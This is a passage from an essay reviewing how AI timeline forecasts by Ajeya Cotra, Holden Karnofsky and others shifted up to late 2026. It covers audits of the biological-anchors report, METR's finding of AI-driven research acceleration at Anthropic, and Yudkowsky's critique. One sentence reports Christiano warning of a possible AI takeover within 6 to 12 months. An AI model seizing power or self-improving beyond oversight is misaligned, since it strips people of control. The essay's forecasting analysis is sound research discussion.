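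She also had reason to expect the measure to break down, because longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the one before, but a month of programming divides fairly well, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could in principle keep working on a project of any size, with some agents assigning the pieces to others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and record-keeping than people would tolerate.

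Cotra suspected that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to check her forecast. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Cotra kept her probability of nearly full automation of AI research in 2026 at 10%. In January, some forecasters, including some she thought expected AI sooner than she did, had told her this was a bit high. After Opus 4.6, it seemed about right to her again. She still thought AI was worse than people at research judgement and creativity, and that automation was much likelier over the next three to five years than in 2026. But she no longer saw any solid trend she could extrapolate to show that it wouldn't happen soon.

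### The speed-up at Anthropic

Cotra had told Wiblin that she would be most worried if a company found that it was making discoveries faster than before. She said this signal would come late but be very clear, whereas benchmarks always level off and nobody could be sure that a perfect score on the current ones meant danger.

In early November 2026 METR published an investigation of whether automation was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic. Its researchers estimated that the company's AI had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before. They thought automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives their range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

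Cotra had not worked on the investigation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published on 6 November, Cotra (2026) called it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years and worked out what the doubling implied for Anthropic's researchers.

Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its two parts add. Write *c* for the growth that comes from training compute and *s* for the growth that comes from better algorithms. If the total doubles while *c* stays the same, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

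$$\frac{2(s+c)-c}{s} = 2+\frac{c}{s}$$

This gives 2.5 if training compute contributes half as much as algorithms and 3 if it contributes equally, which matches Cotra's range. She lowered the bottom of the range to 2 because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

Researchers also need computation for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each. If only labour increases, it must therefore rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Her estimate for late 2026 was about ten times as much labour. She compared this to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day, which is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues.

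Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 12 times, and Cotra remarked on how well the figures agreed. The agreement is weak support. Cotra acknowledged that her own number could easily be much higher or lower, and she had told Wiblin that self-reports have a lot of limitations. She had also mentioned to him a METR trial in which AI tools slowed software developers down. The investigators said that most of what they found most informative was in passages that had to stay secret.

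In the subtitle of her post, Cotra writes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, would follow within a year on a "naive extrapolation" if the acceleration compounds. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, reads her use of "naively" in the same post as acknowledging that the reasoning is oversimplified. The figure follows from one assumption about compounding and does not represent her new median.

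Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also updated strongly towards shorter timelines in response to the investigation, provided that METR's findings could be taken at face value. His analysis bears on the objection Cotra's readers had raised in 2022, that a shortage of computation would stop extra labour from helping. In an earlier version, he argued that extra labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into such a shortage. He thought this ruled out the strongest form of the objection, which he had heard from economists. He thought a milder form could still be true, in which the shortage slows progress later or many of the best new methods only work in larger training runs. So he moved only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating by itself once AI had fully taken over the research.

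### Karnofsky after 2021

Karnofsky published fewer numerical forecasts. In March 2022 he defended the broad picture in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, which Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He compared the debate about biological anchors to climate science, where specialists argue endlessly over parameters that nobody can estimate well. He thought this was no reason to discount the conclusions they agree on.

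Karnofsky's next clear figure comes from a December 2025 comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which is almost certainly his. The writer presents Karnofsky's November 2021 post on bounding as a record of his own state of mind, and mentions overseeing Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, put the chance of transformative AI above 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so", but did not give the rest of his probability distribution.

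This put him outside the range that he had been able to sympathise with in 2021, which stopped at 50% for 2036.

He didn't explain what had changed his mind, but he now thought that Kokotajlo, who had challenged him in the comments on the 2021 post, had the better argument. They had disagreed about the "point of no return", an idea that Cotra questioned in 2022. Kokotajlo said he would be mildly surprised if it had not come by 2036. He argued that AI could get there by several routes, and would fall short only if all of them failed: a model might carry over skills from short tasks to long ones, developers might break long tasks into short ones, or somebody might find a method that needs less data.

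Karnofsky answered that people could have listed several routes in 1970 or 1990 too. He accepted that models close to the size of the brain were new. But he said that GPT-3, which was within a factor of a thousand of brain size, had been out for more than a year and nobody seemed to have got it to do economically relevant work in a very human way, so he could not get above 50%. By the end of 2025, AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year, which largely removed this reason for caution.

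Karnofsky conceded that his old timelines might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but said he knew of very few people who had contradicted them with forecasts that were both correct and as specific. He found Yudkowsky's statements vague and hard to interpret. He also denied that poor predictions had led to poor decisions. He argued that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent action, and said he had spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

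### What each date refers to

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI (world economy grows ten times faster) | Median 2050 |
| Karnofsky, November 2021 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 |
| Cotra, August 2022 | Transformative AI | Median about 2040 |
| Davidson's model, January 2023 | AI that can do all human cognitive tasks | Median 2043 |
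| Cotra, November 2023 | AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | Median about 2036 |
| Cotra, October 2025 | AI beats top experts at all remote work | Probably early 2030s |
| Karnofsky, December 2025 | Transformative AI | Over 50% by about 2031 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | AI beats top experts in every field | 5% by the end of 2026 |
| Cotra, January and March 2026 | AI research almost fully automated | 10% by the end of 2026 |
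| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a "naive extrapolation" |

Cotra's date moved from 2040 in 2022 to 2036 in 2023, but she may not have changed her mind, because the two dates were for different targets. The first was for AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. The second was for AI that replaces remote workers, which is easier, so a forecaster could consistently expect it four years earlier. Her October 2025 forecast did shorten her timeline, since it gave an earlier date for a harder target. AI that beats the best experts at all remote work, the new target, could also replace nearly every remote worker. Karnofsky's forecasts are the simplest to compare because he was discussing the same target both times. The date by which he gave it a 50% chance moved by nearly thirty years.

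Cotra had already considered shorter timelines in 2020. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the results she got from more aggressive and more conservative inputs. The aggressive inputs gave a median of 2040 and a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Her actual median moved to 2040 within two years.

The original definition is demanding enough that some people still defend dates near the original ones. Matthew Barnett commented on Yudkowsky's post that meeting it would require the economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year, when most economists consider even 6% implausible this century. In December 2025 his median date for this was around 2045, and he didn't think anything had falsified the 2020 report. The report's "AGI by 2050" and a 2026 forecast of automated AI research are partly forecasts of different events.

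The inputs to Cotra's forecasts changed along with the targets. In 2020 she multiplied the size of a brain-like network by the length of the tasks it would train on. In 2023 she counted steps between language models. By January 2026 she was extending trends in task length, benchmark scores and revenue, and in November of that year she worked from a company's measured rate of progress. Her November calculation still splits AI progress into computation and algorithms, as the 2020 report did, but none of its numbers come from a brain or from evolution. The newer methods also produce near-term predictions, which Yudkowsky had asked for and the old method lacked. Her time-horizon forecast looked too low within two months because progress was faster than she expected.

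### Other forecasters

People with no stake in biological anchors also shortened their timelines. In Katja Grace's surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, a little over a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

Christiano's change is the most striking among the people close to Cotra's report. In 2023 Cotra thought his timelines were perhaps a bit longer than hers, because he expected practical difficulties to slow everything down. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that by November 2026 Christiano was warning of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and calling for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel by then expected superintelligence by 2030.

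During 2025, two forecasters who followed the subject closely pushed their medians back by about two years, one from 2032 to 2034 for the full automation of AI research and the other from 2031 to 2033 for AI that outperforms top experts. In the same period, Cotra was finding that she had overestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2026, a researcher writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, because AI was doing so well on very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers the growth of AI revenue, METR's time horizons and a breakthrough in mathematics, along with AI's continuing difficulty in running a business.

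Kokotajlo now works with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. As late as August 2026 he had the shortest timeline in the group, with a 50% chance before 2029 of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not have both. After METR's investigation, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this to happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They calculated that AI was already making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of their scenario.

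Some people had also expected AI this early long before METR published any report. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected forecasts from eight of its staff. He reported in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that their medians for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, with five of the eight between 2032 and 2035. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. If he is right, her later forecasts moved closer to what some of her colleagues already believed.

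Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that people changed their views too quickly in November. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to suspect that much of Anthropic's progress came from having more computation for experiments, in which case AI labour would explain less of it. He also argues that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come later, when AI has to learn fields where data are hard to collect, a stage that METR's investigators did not study.

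His second point applies to Cotra's post as much as to the AI Futures Project's forecast. It also makes the agreement among the November forecasts weaker evidence. Cotra, Davidson, Lifland and Kokotajlo all changed their forecasts or argued on the basis of the same investigation of one company, so if METR's estimate is wrong, all four are wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also commented on Cotra's post before she published it. Karnofsky moved to 2031 and Cotra to the early 2030s about a year before that investigation, so those changes do not depend on it.

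## What made the 2020 forecast too late

Part of the 2020 forecast can be checked before transformative AI arrives. Cotra had to assume how fast spending would grow and how fast chips and algorithms would improve, and researchers have since measured all three. In early 2025 John Crox compared the measurements with the inputs to Davidson's model. In February 2026 Scott Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that one bad estimate, for algorithmic progress, had caused most of the error.

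### Expected and measured growth

Both men took their measurements from Epoch AI. The right-hand column below gives the figures Crox used.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025, then × 1.3 a year | about × 2.5 a year |
| FLOP per dollar | × 1.3 a year | × 1.35 to 1.6 a year |
| Length of training runs | no change | increasing |
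| Algorithmic progress | × 1.2 to 1.4 a year | about × 3 a year |

Effective compute is the product of all four. By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times. Algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0 to the measured growth, where the forecasters had expected 1.3. Physical computation contributed 3.6, where their figures imply about 2.8. The shortfall therefore splits into two parts:

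$$\frac{10.7}{3.6} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\frac{3.0}{1.3}}_{\text{algorithms}} \times \underbrace{\frac{3.6}{2.8}}_{\text{physical compute}}$$

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the 2020 forecast's error. The rest probably comes largely from longer training runs, which neither model included. Alexander thought leaving them out had been a reasonable simplification in 2020.

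Crox's own totals are further apart, at about 2.5 times a year for the growth in Davidson's model and about 12 times a year for the measured growth. Newer data would widen the gap further. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in physical training compute alone at 5 times a year.

### Crossing eleven orders of magnitude

The median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the time needed to cross that distance is

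$$t = \frac{11}{\log_{10} g}$$

This gives about 20 years at the expected rate of 3.6 and about 11 years at the measured rate of 10.7. The same calculation for all six anchors, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, gives these dates:

| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 4.5 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 7.5 | 2034 | 2027 |
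| Genome | 10 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 11 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 14.5 | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 17.5 | 2052 | 2037 |

The third column shows that constant growth is a simplification. Under Cotra's own assumptions, the medium-horizon run becomes affordable in about 2047, not 2040, because she expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and much more slowly afterwards. Her long-run growth rate for effective compute was only about 2.2 times a year. Five years of growth at 3.6 times a year, followed by growth at 2.2, gives 2049. Crox's figure of 2.5, held constant, gives 2048, so it fits the whole period better than Alexander's.

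The measured rate is unlikely to last either. If it did, the largest training run of 2031 would take nearly 3×10²⁹ physical FLOP, more than 500 times the 5×10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Crox expected electricity supply to become a constraint at around 10²⁹ FLOP. He also thought spending could keep growing at this pace only until about 2030. After that, a leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train one generation of models, and roughly as much again to serve customers. Chip supply is another reason to expect a slowdown, because according to Epoch AI the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the largest training runs.

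A slowdown in 2030 would have little effect on the medium-horizon date. Effective compute would by then have grown by more than 10 of the 11 orders of magnitude needed, and the rest would take about two years even at Cotra's slow rate. The long-horizon date would slip from 2034 to about 2042. AI that speeds up research, as METR found at Anthropic, would make all the dates earlier.

### Why the image-classifier data misled

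Cotra based her rate mainly on a 2020 OpenAI analysis by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that had started the deep learning boom in 2012. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. They also reported that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time every 13 months for two decades. Christiano told Cotra that Katja Grace's older survey suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

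Cotra then assumed slower progress towards a transformative model. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment and expected some readers to want a faster rate.

The OpenAI data showed a rate of 1.7 times a year when the true rate for leading AI was nearer 3, and Cotra then lowered the 1.7 to about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error and the data for the rest. If she had used the OpenAI rate unadjusted, the crossing in the worked example would have taken about 16 years instead of 20.

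The data understated the speed of algorithmic progress because they measured it on an easy task. Alexander cites later research in which its apparent speed varies by a factor of ten, depending on whether the task is easy or hard. By 2019 researchers had found most of the ways to reach AlexNet's accuracy with less compute, but far more remained to be found at the frontier. Some inventions also help only in large models. David Schneider-Joseph, who discussed the update with Crox, gave the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It performs better than older designs at today's sizes but worse in small models, so measuring progress by retraining small classifiers would miss most of its value.

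Cotra also slowed the rate partly because a transformative model might need several separate advances. That reason turned out to be weaker than it looked in 2020, because with language models, the whole industry had one general system to improve and companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it.

### How fast algorithmic progress is now

A factor of 3 a year is still the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, and researchers have reached it in different ways. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) started from what customers pay to run models. The price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attribute a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms. However, this measures the cost of running a model, and Cotra needed the cost of training one. *A Rosetta Stone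 for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on a common scale. Its estimates are somewhat higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that the usual figure is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the initial stage of training. It estimates that from 2023 to 2025, with later training included, the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This rate is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because developers who are catching up can learn from more advanced models.

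Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the yearly gain from algorithmic progress is severalfold, and possibly tenfold or more. It also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. Most of the gain may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name.

Some improvements don't fit a yearly multiplier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how the original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but its memory demands left the chips almost idle on all but fairly short texts. A technique from 2019 made longer texts practical. Extra computation would have been a very poor substitute for it, which is a small example of what Yudkowsky had said about the methods of 2006.

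All this uncertainty is on the high side of Cotra's figure. None of these estimates comes near 1.3.

### What the forecast got right

Cotra's forecast of the largest training runs held up well. Under her 2020 assumptions about the price of computation and how fast it would fall, a billion dollars would buy 4×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4 is within about 25% of that. The match involved some luck, because two errors seem to have offset each other. By her own 2022 correction, she had overestimated the price of computation by a factor of nearly ten, but companies seem to have spent less on a single run than she expected. Crox quotes an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of early 2025, compared with the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on all its computation in 2024.

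Her dollar figure was still far more accurate than those superforecasters gave in a 2022 tournament. These forecasters, chosen for their record of accurate predictions, expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, OpenAI passed their 2050 figure about 25 years early. One reader of Alexander's audit conceded that Cotra had been right. He recalled thinking in 2020 that she did not understand investment markets, because spending on that scale would need money from cautious lenders as well as venture capital.

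Another reader thought Alexander was unfair to the 2020 report, since nobody could have known that ChatGPT would set off an investment boom. Alexander replied that Cotra had more or less predicted the spending. The boom therefore can't explain much of the error before 2025. It matters more for the years after 2025, when she expected spending to slow down.

### Critics who named the weak inputs

Two critics had identified the problem with algorithmic progress long before the audits. One of them, the blogger nostalgebraist, mainly argued that Cotra's report was an elaborate restatement of one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper as Moore's law predicts. If it does, enough computation for any anchor will eventually be affordable. He added, almost as an aside, that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra said she had spent the least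 time on it. He praised this openness but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things".

Alexander rejects nostalgebraist's main argument. He thinks a forecast can depend on Moore's law and still be useful for turning it into a date, and that AI will probably arrive before Moore's law fails. But he thinks nostalgebraist's aside was correct and more important than nostalgebraist realised.

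Marius Hobbhahn, whom Alexander identifies with the safety organisation Apollo Research, went further and changed the spreadsheet. In Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he argued that language models were improving faster than image classifiers, and that Cotra's estimate left out a billion-dollar industry of compilers, software libraries and specialised chips. He also thought a model might need less computation than a brain, because people learn from little data and can't learn in parallel. His main changes were these:

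| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Model's computation per second, compared with a brain | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
| Weight on the short-horizon anchor | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Weight on evolution and genome together | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

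A third version, which he adjusted for wars, pandemics and other things missing from the model, had a median of about 2041. By December 2023 he considered even the aggressive version too slow, and his median was 2030 or earlier. He also withdrew the one change he had made towards later dates, an assumption of slower hardware progress, because he had judged chips by their performance on a high-precision kind of arithmetic that AI developers had largely stopped using.

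In Hobbhahn's aggressive scenario, algorithms improve by at most 2 times a year, which is slower than the usual estimate of 3 times. He reached the 2030s largely by lowering his estimate of the computation required, so his early dates do not come only from correcting the input that Alexander blames.

Hobbhahn also objected that Cotra gave the training requirement a distribution 22 orders of magnitude wide but used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation. This made the model overconfident. Alexander suggests that if she had used distributions for those inputs too, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. The added distributions would also have given more probability to very early dates. The 2020 model gave less than 10% probability to a date as early as many forecasters' current median.

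In the December 2025 discussion of Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, Daniel Kokotajlo said that he had got an early median, around 2030, from the same spreadsheet by changing each of Cotra's inputs to the value he thought more accurate. Yudkowsky suspected that Kokotajlo's intuition had come before his choice of inputs. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the spreadsheet had shifted his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

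### Was it only one wrong input?

Alexander argues that correcting the forecast's estimate of algorithmic progress would alone have brought it very close to present expectations. He cites Crox's recalculation, which gives about 2030, but both claims need qualifying.

Cotra assumed both a speed and a ceiling for algorithmic progress. She allowed it to reduce the medium-horizon compute requirement by at most a factor of about 1,000. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it reaches that ceiling in a little over six years, in 2026. Correcting only the speed therefore makes the medium-horizon run affordable in about 2045, just two years earlier than before. Removing the ceiling as well moves the date to about 2033. Alexander's conclusion holds only if both assumptions change, and nobody has measured where the ceiling is.

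Crox's date of 2030 also depends on both measured growth rates and a lower training requirement. The version of Davidson's model that he used gave 2040 for AI that can do all the tasks in the economy. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved this to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement, measured in computation using 2022 methods, from 10³⁶ to about 2×10³² FLOP moved it the rest of the way to 2030. Crox called this the more debatable of his two changes.

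Crox reached the lower figure by starting from existing AI. He used surveys of AI researchers and METR's tests of research engineering to guess that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He estimated their effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson had assumed that automating all the tasks takes about a million times more effective compute than automating 1% of them, and Crox scaled up from 2.5% accordingly. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. When he varied the assumptions and allowed for slower growth in spending, he got dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

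About half of the improvement in Crox's forecast comes from replacing the old training requirement with a guess about how much research AI can already do. This is a sensible way to estimate the requirement, but it abandons the biological part of the method, so the result shouldn't count as a vindication of the 2020 anchors.

Alexander argues separately that the anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days hardly changes the result. He also tries to check the horizons against METR's measurements, and considers the shortest one ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds.

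That check confuses METR's time horizon, which is how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person, with Cotra's effective horizon length, which is how long it takes to get feedback during training. A model trained mainly to predict the next word, with feedback about once a second, might still complete tasks that take a person several hours. If so, METR's results would support the short-horizon anchor, because they would count against Cotra's concern that long tasks would require training with long horizons.

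The growth rates allow a rough test of the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute. Growing 10.7 times a year, effective compute passed that anchor's median in about 2024. AI had not made the world economy grow ten times faster by December 2026, so the median looks too low, although the anchor's distribution extends well above it and the economy may respond slowly. Effective compute is on course to pass the short-horizon median in 2027. It is still several years from reaching the medium-horizon anchor, on which the 2020 median mostly depended, and there is no direct evidence that this anchor's figure is right.

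Until then, a forecaster can get a wide range of dates from the same framework. Kokotajlo got about 2030 and Hobbhahn 2032 to 2041, while the changes Alexander tried in *Biological Anchors* gave about 2065. Kokotajlo regarded this flexibility as a strength. For example, somebody who thought data were the real bottleneck could still use the framework by raising the training requirement and adding a trend for data collection. But because the framework can accommodate nearly any opinion, it is little evidence in its favor if one set of inputs gives the right date.

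Measuring the growth rates has removed part of that freedom. The medians of the anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of 13 orders of magnitude. At Cotra's long-run growth rate of 2.2 times a year, moving from the bottom of that range to the top delays the date by 38 years. At the measured rate, it delays the date by less than 13 years. As long as that rate lasts, a mistake about the anchors shifts the date by about a third as many years as it would have in Cotra's model.

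## Did the revisions concede anything to Yudkowsky?

The biological anchors framework can produce a date of 2030 for one user and 2065 for another, so its results cannot show who was right about the framework. Evidence of a concession has to come from what Cotra and Karnofsky wrote and did. They might have credited the critique with changing their minds, accepted its premises without mentioning it, or reached its conclusion for their own reasons.

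There is hardly any evidence that Cotra or Karnofsky credited Yudkowsky. Cotra thanked other people in 2022, and in 2023 she named others who she said had been more correct than she was. Karnofsky credited Kokotajlo. In an online comment, Cotra wrote that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. She thinks they understand the important arguments about as well as anyone and have far more practical experience with the best AI systems.

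The critique may still have influenced her. She read it and answered it eight months before her first revision, and two people she later thanked, Shulman and Kokotajlo, took part in the same discussion. But Shulman argued in that discussion for the importance of hardware, and Kokotajlo defended her framework. If the critique influenced her through them, they would have passed on little of its case against the method.

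### The five claims

Yudkowsky's first claim was that brains and evolution provide almost no information about what AI needs. Cotra now behaves as if she accepted this, because none of her forecasts since 2023 uses a number taken from a brain. But she seems to have dropped those numbers for a different reason. In 2020, no AI system was close enough to a human researcher for anyone to measure the gap directly. By 2023, she was willing to estimate it in jumps between language models. Switching to a more direct estimate does not imply that the brain comparison was uninformative. Cotra never called that comparison invalid, and she praised Moravec's forecast in the same discussion in which she moved away from comparing AI to brains.

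Her new methods would not satisfy Yudkowsky either. She extends trends in time horizons, benchmark scores and revenue, assuming that progress will continue at roughly its past rate. According to both claim 2 and claim 3, a forecaster cannot know this.

The closest thing to an acceptance of claim 1 comes from someone who rejects the critique. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, called the biological method the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others. The researcher admitted that it is hard to believe the method's central assumption, that human-made things lag behind natural ones by roughly the same factor in every field. The written support for this assumption is an eight-page document comparing a few cases. The researcher asked which measures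 of performance the rule covers, and why Cotra matched the size of a network to the size of a brain rather than the network's training to the brain's. Nobody had tested whether the gap looks equally uniform for the technology of 1950 or 2000, as it should if it is the same in every field at every date.

Another participant asked how much a "kind of crazy" argument should change anyone's view, even if it is the best one available. People can produce crazy arguments for any arrival year, so one for 2050 is little evidence for 2050. The researcher answered that someone with almost no opinion can reasonably change their view a lot in response to the first argument that has some connection to reality. That is a fair defence of using the anchors in 2020, but it also implies that forecasters should drop them when they find something better, as Cotra did.

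**Yudkowsky's second claim was that new methods would make the calculation irrelevant.** In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander looked for a change on the scale of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 and several companies could build in 1920. He found two trends that had sped up. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra's forecast already took into account. Time horizons began lengthening faster around 2024, when developers let models use much more computation to reason before answering. Alexander thinks this second change matters but falls short of what Yudkowsky was predicting.

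Later evidence has supported Claim 2 more on how fast methods would change than on how different they would be. If MIRI's estimate of algorithmic progress from 2023 to 2025 is correct, Cotra's slow and steady rate looks as unrealistic as Yudkowsky said it was. But much of that progress comes from training that follows the initial text prediction, a combination Cotra had already described in August 2022 with her GPT-N anchor. Claim 2 could still come true if AI systems that do research find a very different method, but Cotra's revisions don't depend on one.

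Cotra has plainly not accepted **claim 3**, that nobody can know the date until shortly before. She publishes more forecasts with dates than she did in 2020, and they cover shorter periods. On the other side, her time-horizon forecast failed within two months, and in March 2026 she could find no solid trend that ruled out full automation of AI research soon. She also defers to Greenblatt and the engineers, which fits the exception Yudkowsky allowed for people at the frontier of a field. She has moved towards claim 3 in choosing whom to trust, but she still rejects the accompanying advice to stop giving dates.

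The revisions count against Yudkowsky's claim 4, that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 30 years away in 2020 and 18 years away in August 2022. Over four years, Karnofsky's went from 39 years away to about six. Under Platt's law, both gaps should have stayed the same.

A constant distance would not have shown bad forecasting anyway. Suppose somebody correctly believes that AI has the same small chance *h* of arriving in every year. The median is 30 years away when

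$$(1-h)^{30} = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad h \approx 2.3\%$$

If AI does not arrive this year, the same calculation will give 30 years again next year. The forecaster's median therefore moves a year later each year, without any error or bias.

Cotra and Karnofsky both came to agree with **claim 5, that the dates are too late**, and this is the one claim their revisions clearly support. The best argument for calling it a concession is that the forecast was wrong mainly about algorithmic progress, and Yudkowsky had based the claim on the growth of knowledge. However, he expected knowledge to grow in jumps that no yearly rate could describe, but the audits still found a yearly rate, only much higher than Cotra's. She had also shortened her timelines in 2022 without changing her rate, so she reached his conclusion for different reasons.

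Nobody can yet tell whether the forecast's timelines were right. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, titotal objected that Yudkowsky was calling timelines "bad" before the predicted event had happened.

### The December 2025 dispute

Yudkowsky posted that request on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 December 2025. People kept asking him in private what he thought of effective altruism, the charitable movement to which Open Philanthropy is close, and he felt guilty about giving answers that nobody had been able to correct. He said that the foundation, and effective altruists in Oxford, had believed that AI was thirty or more years away and had at most a 10% chance of ruining humanity. He thought they had reached these beliefs by bad reasoning, used them to decide what to fund, and promoted them at the expense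 of better ones.

He used Cotra's report as his example for timelines and a report by Joe Carlsmith, which put the danger at about 5%, as his example for risk. He recalled staff telling him in person that both were representative and that MIRI should address such views if it wanted a grant.

Yudkowsky said that to change his mind, somebody would have to show that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funding, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He did not think it was enough that the foundation tolerated dissent, or that Karnofsky had said there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He compared Karnofsky's statement to one made by a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While somebody else is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats, the man tells them that his analysis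 does allow a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink as early as next week.

In the comments, Yudkowsky called his 2021 critique clearly correct in retrospect and said it had "roughly zero impact" on Open Philanthropy. He wrote that he had expected this and so had not spent more effort on an organisation he considered beyond repair. He blamed Open Philanthropy more than Cotra because it had chosen whose opinions to sponsor.

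Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the most direct answer on funding. He said that many of the foundation's staff had medians under thirty years and put the risk above 10%. He added that many thought money could do more good if AI came soon, so they looked for grants that would help in that case. His impression was that most of the foundation's AI safety funding had gone to such grants. He pointed to a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would have had a lower priority without the 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Shlegeris argued that the staff would have made very different decisions if they had simply done what was best for a world with distant and fairly safe AI.

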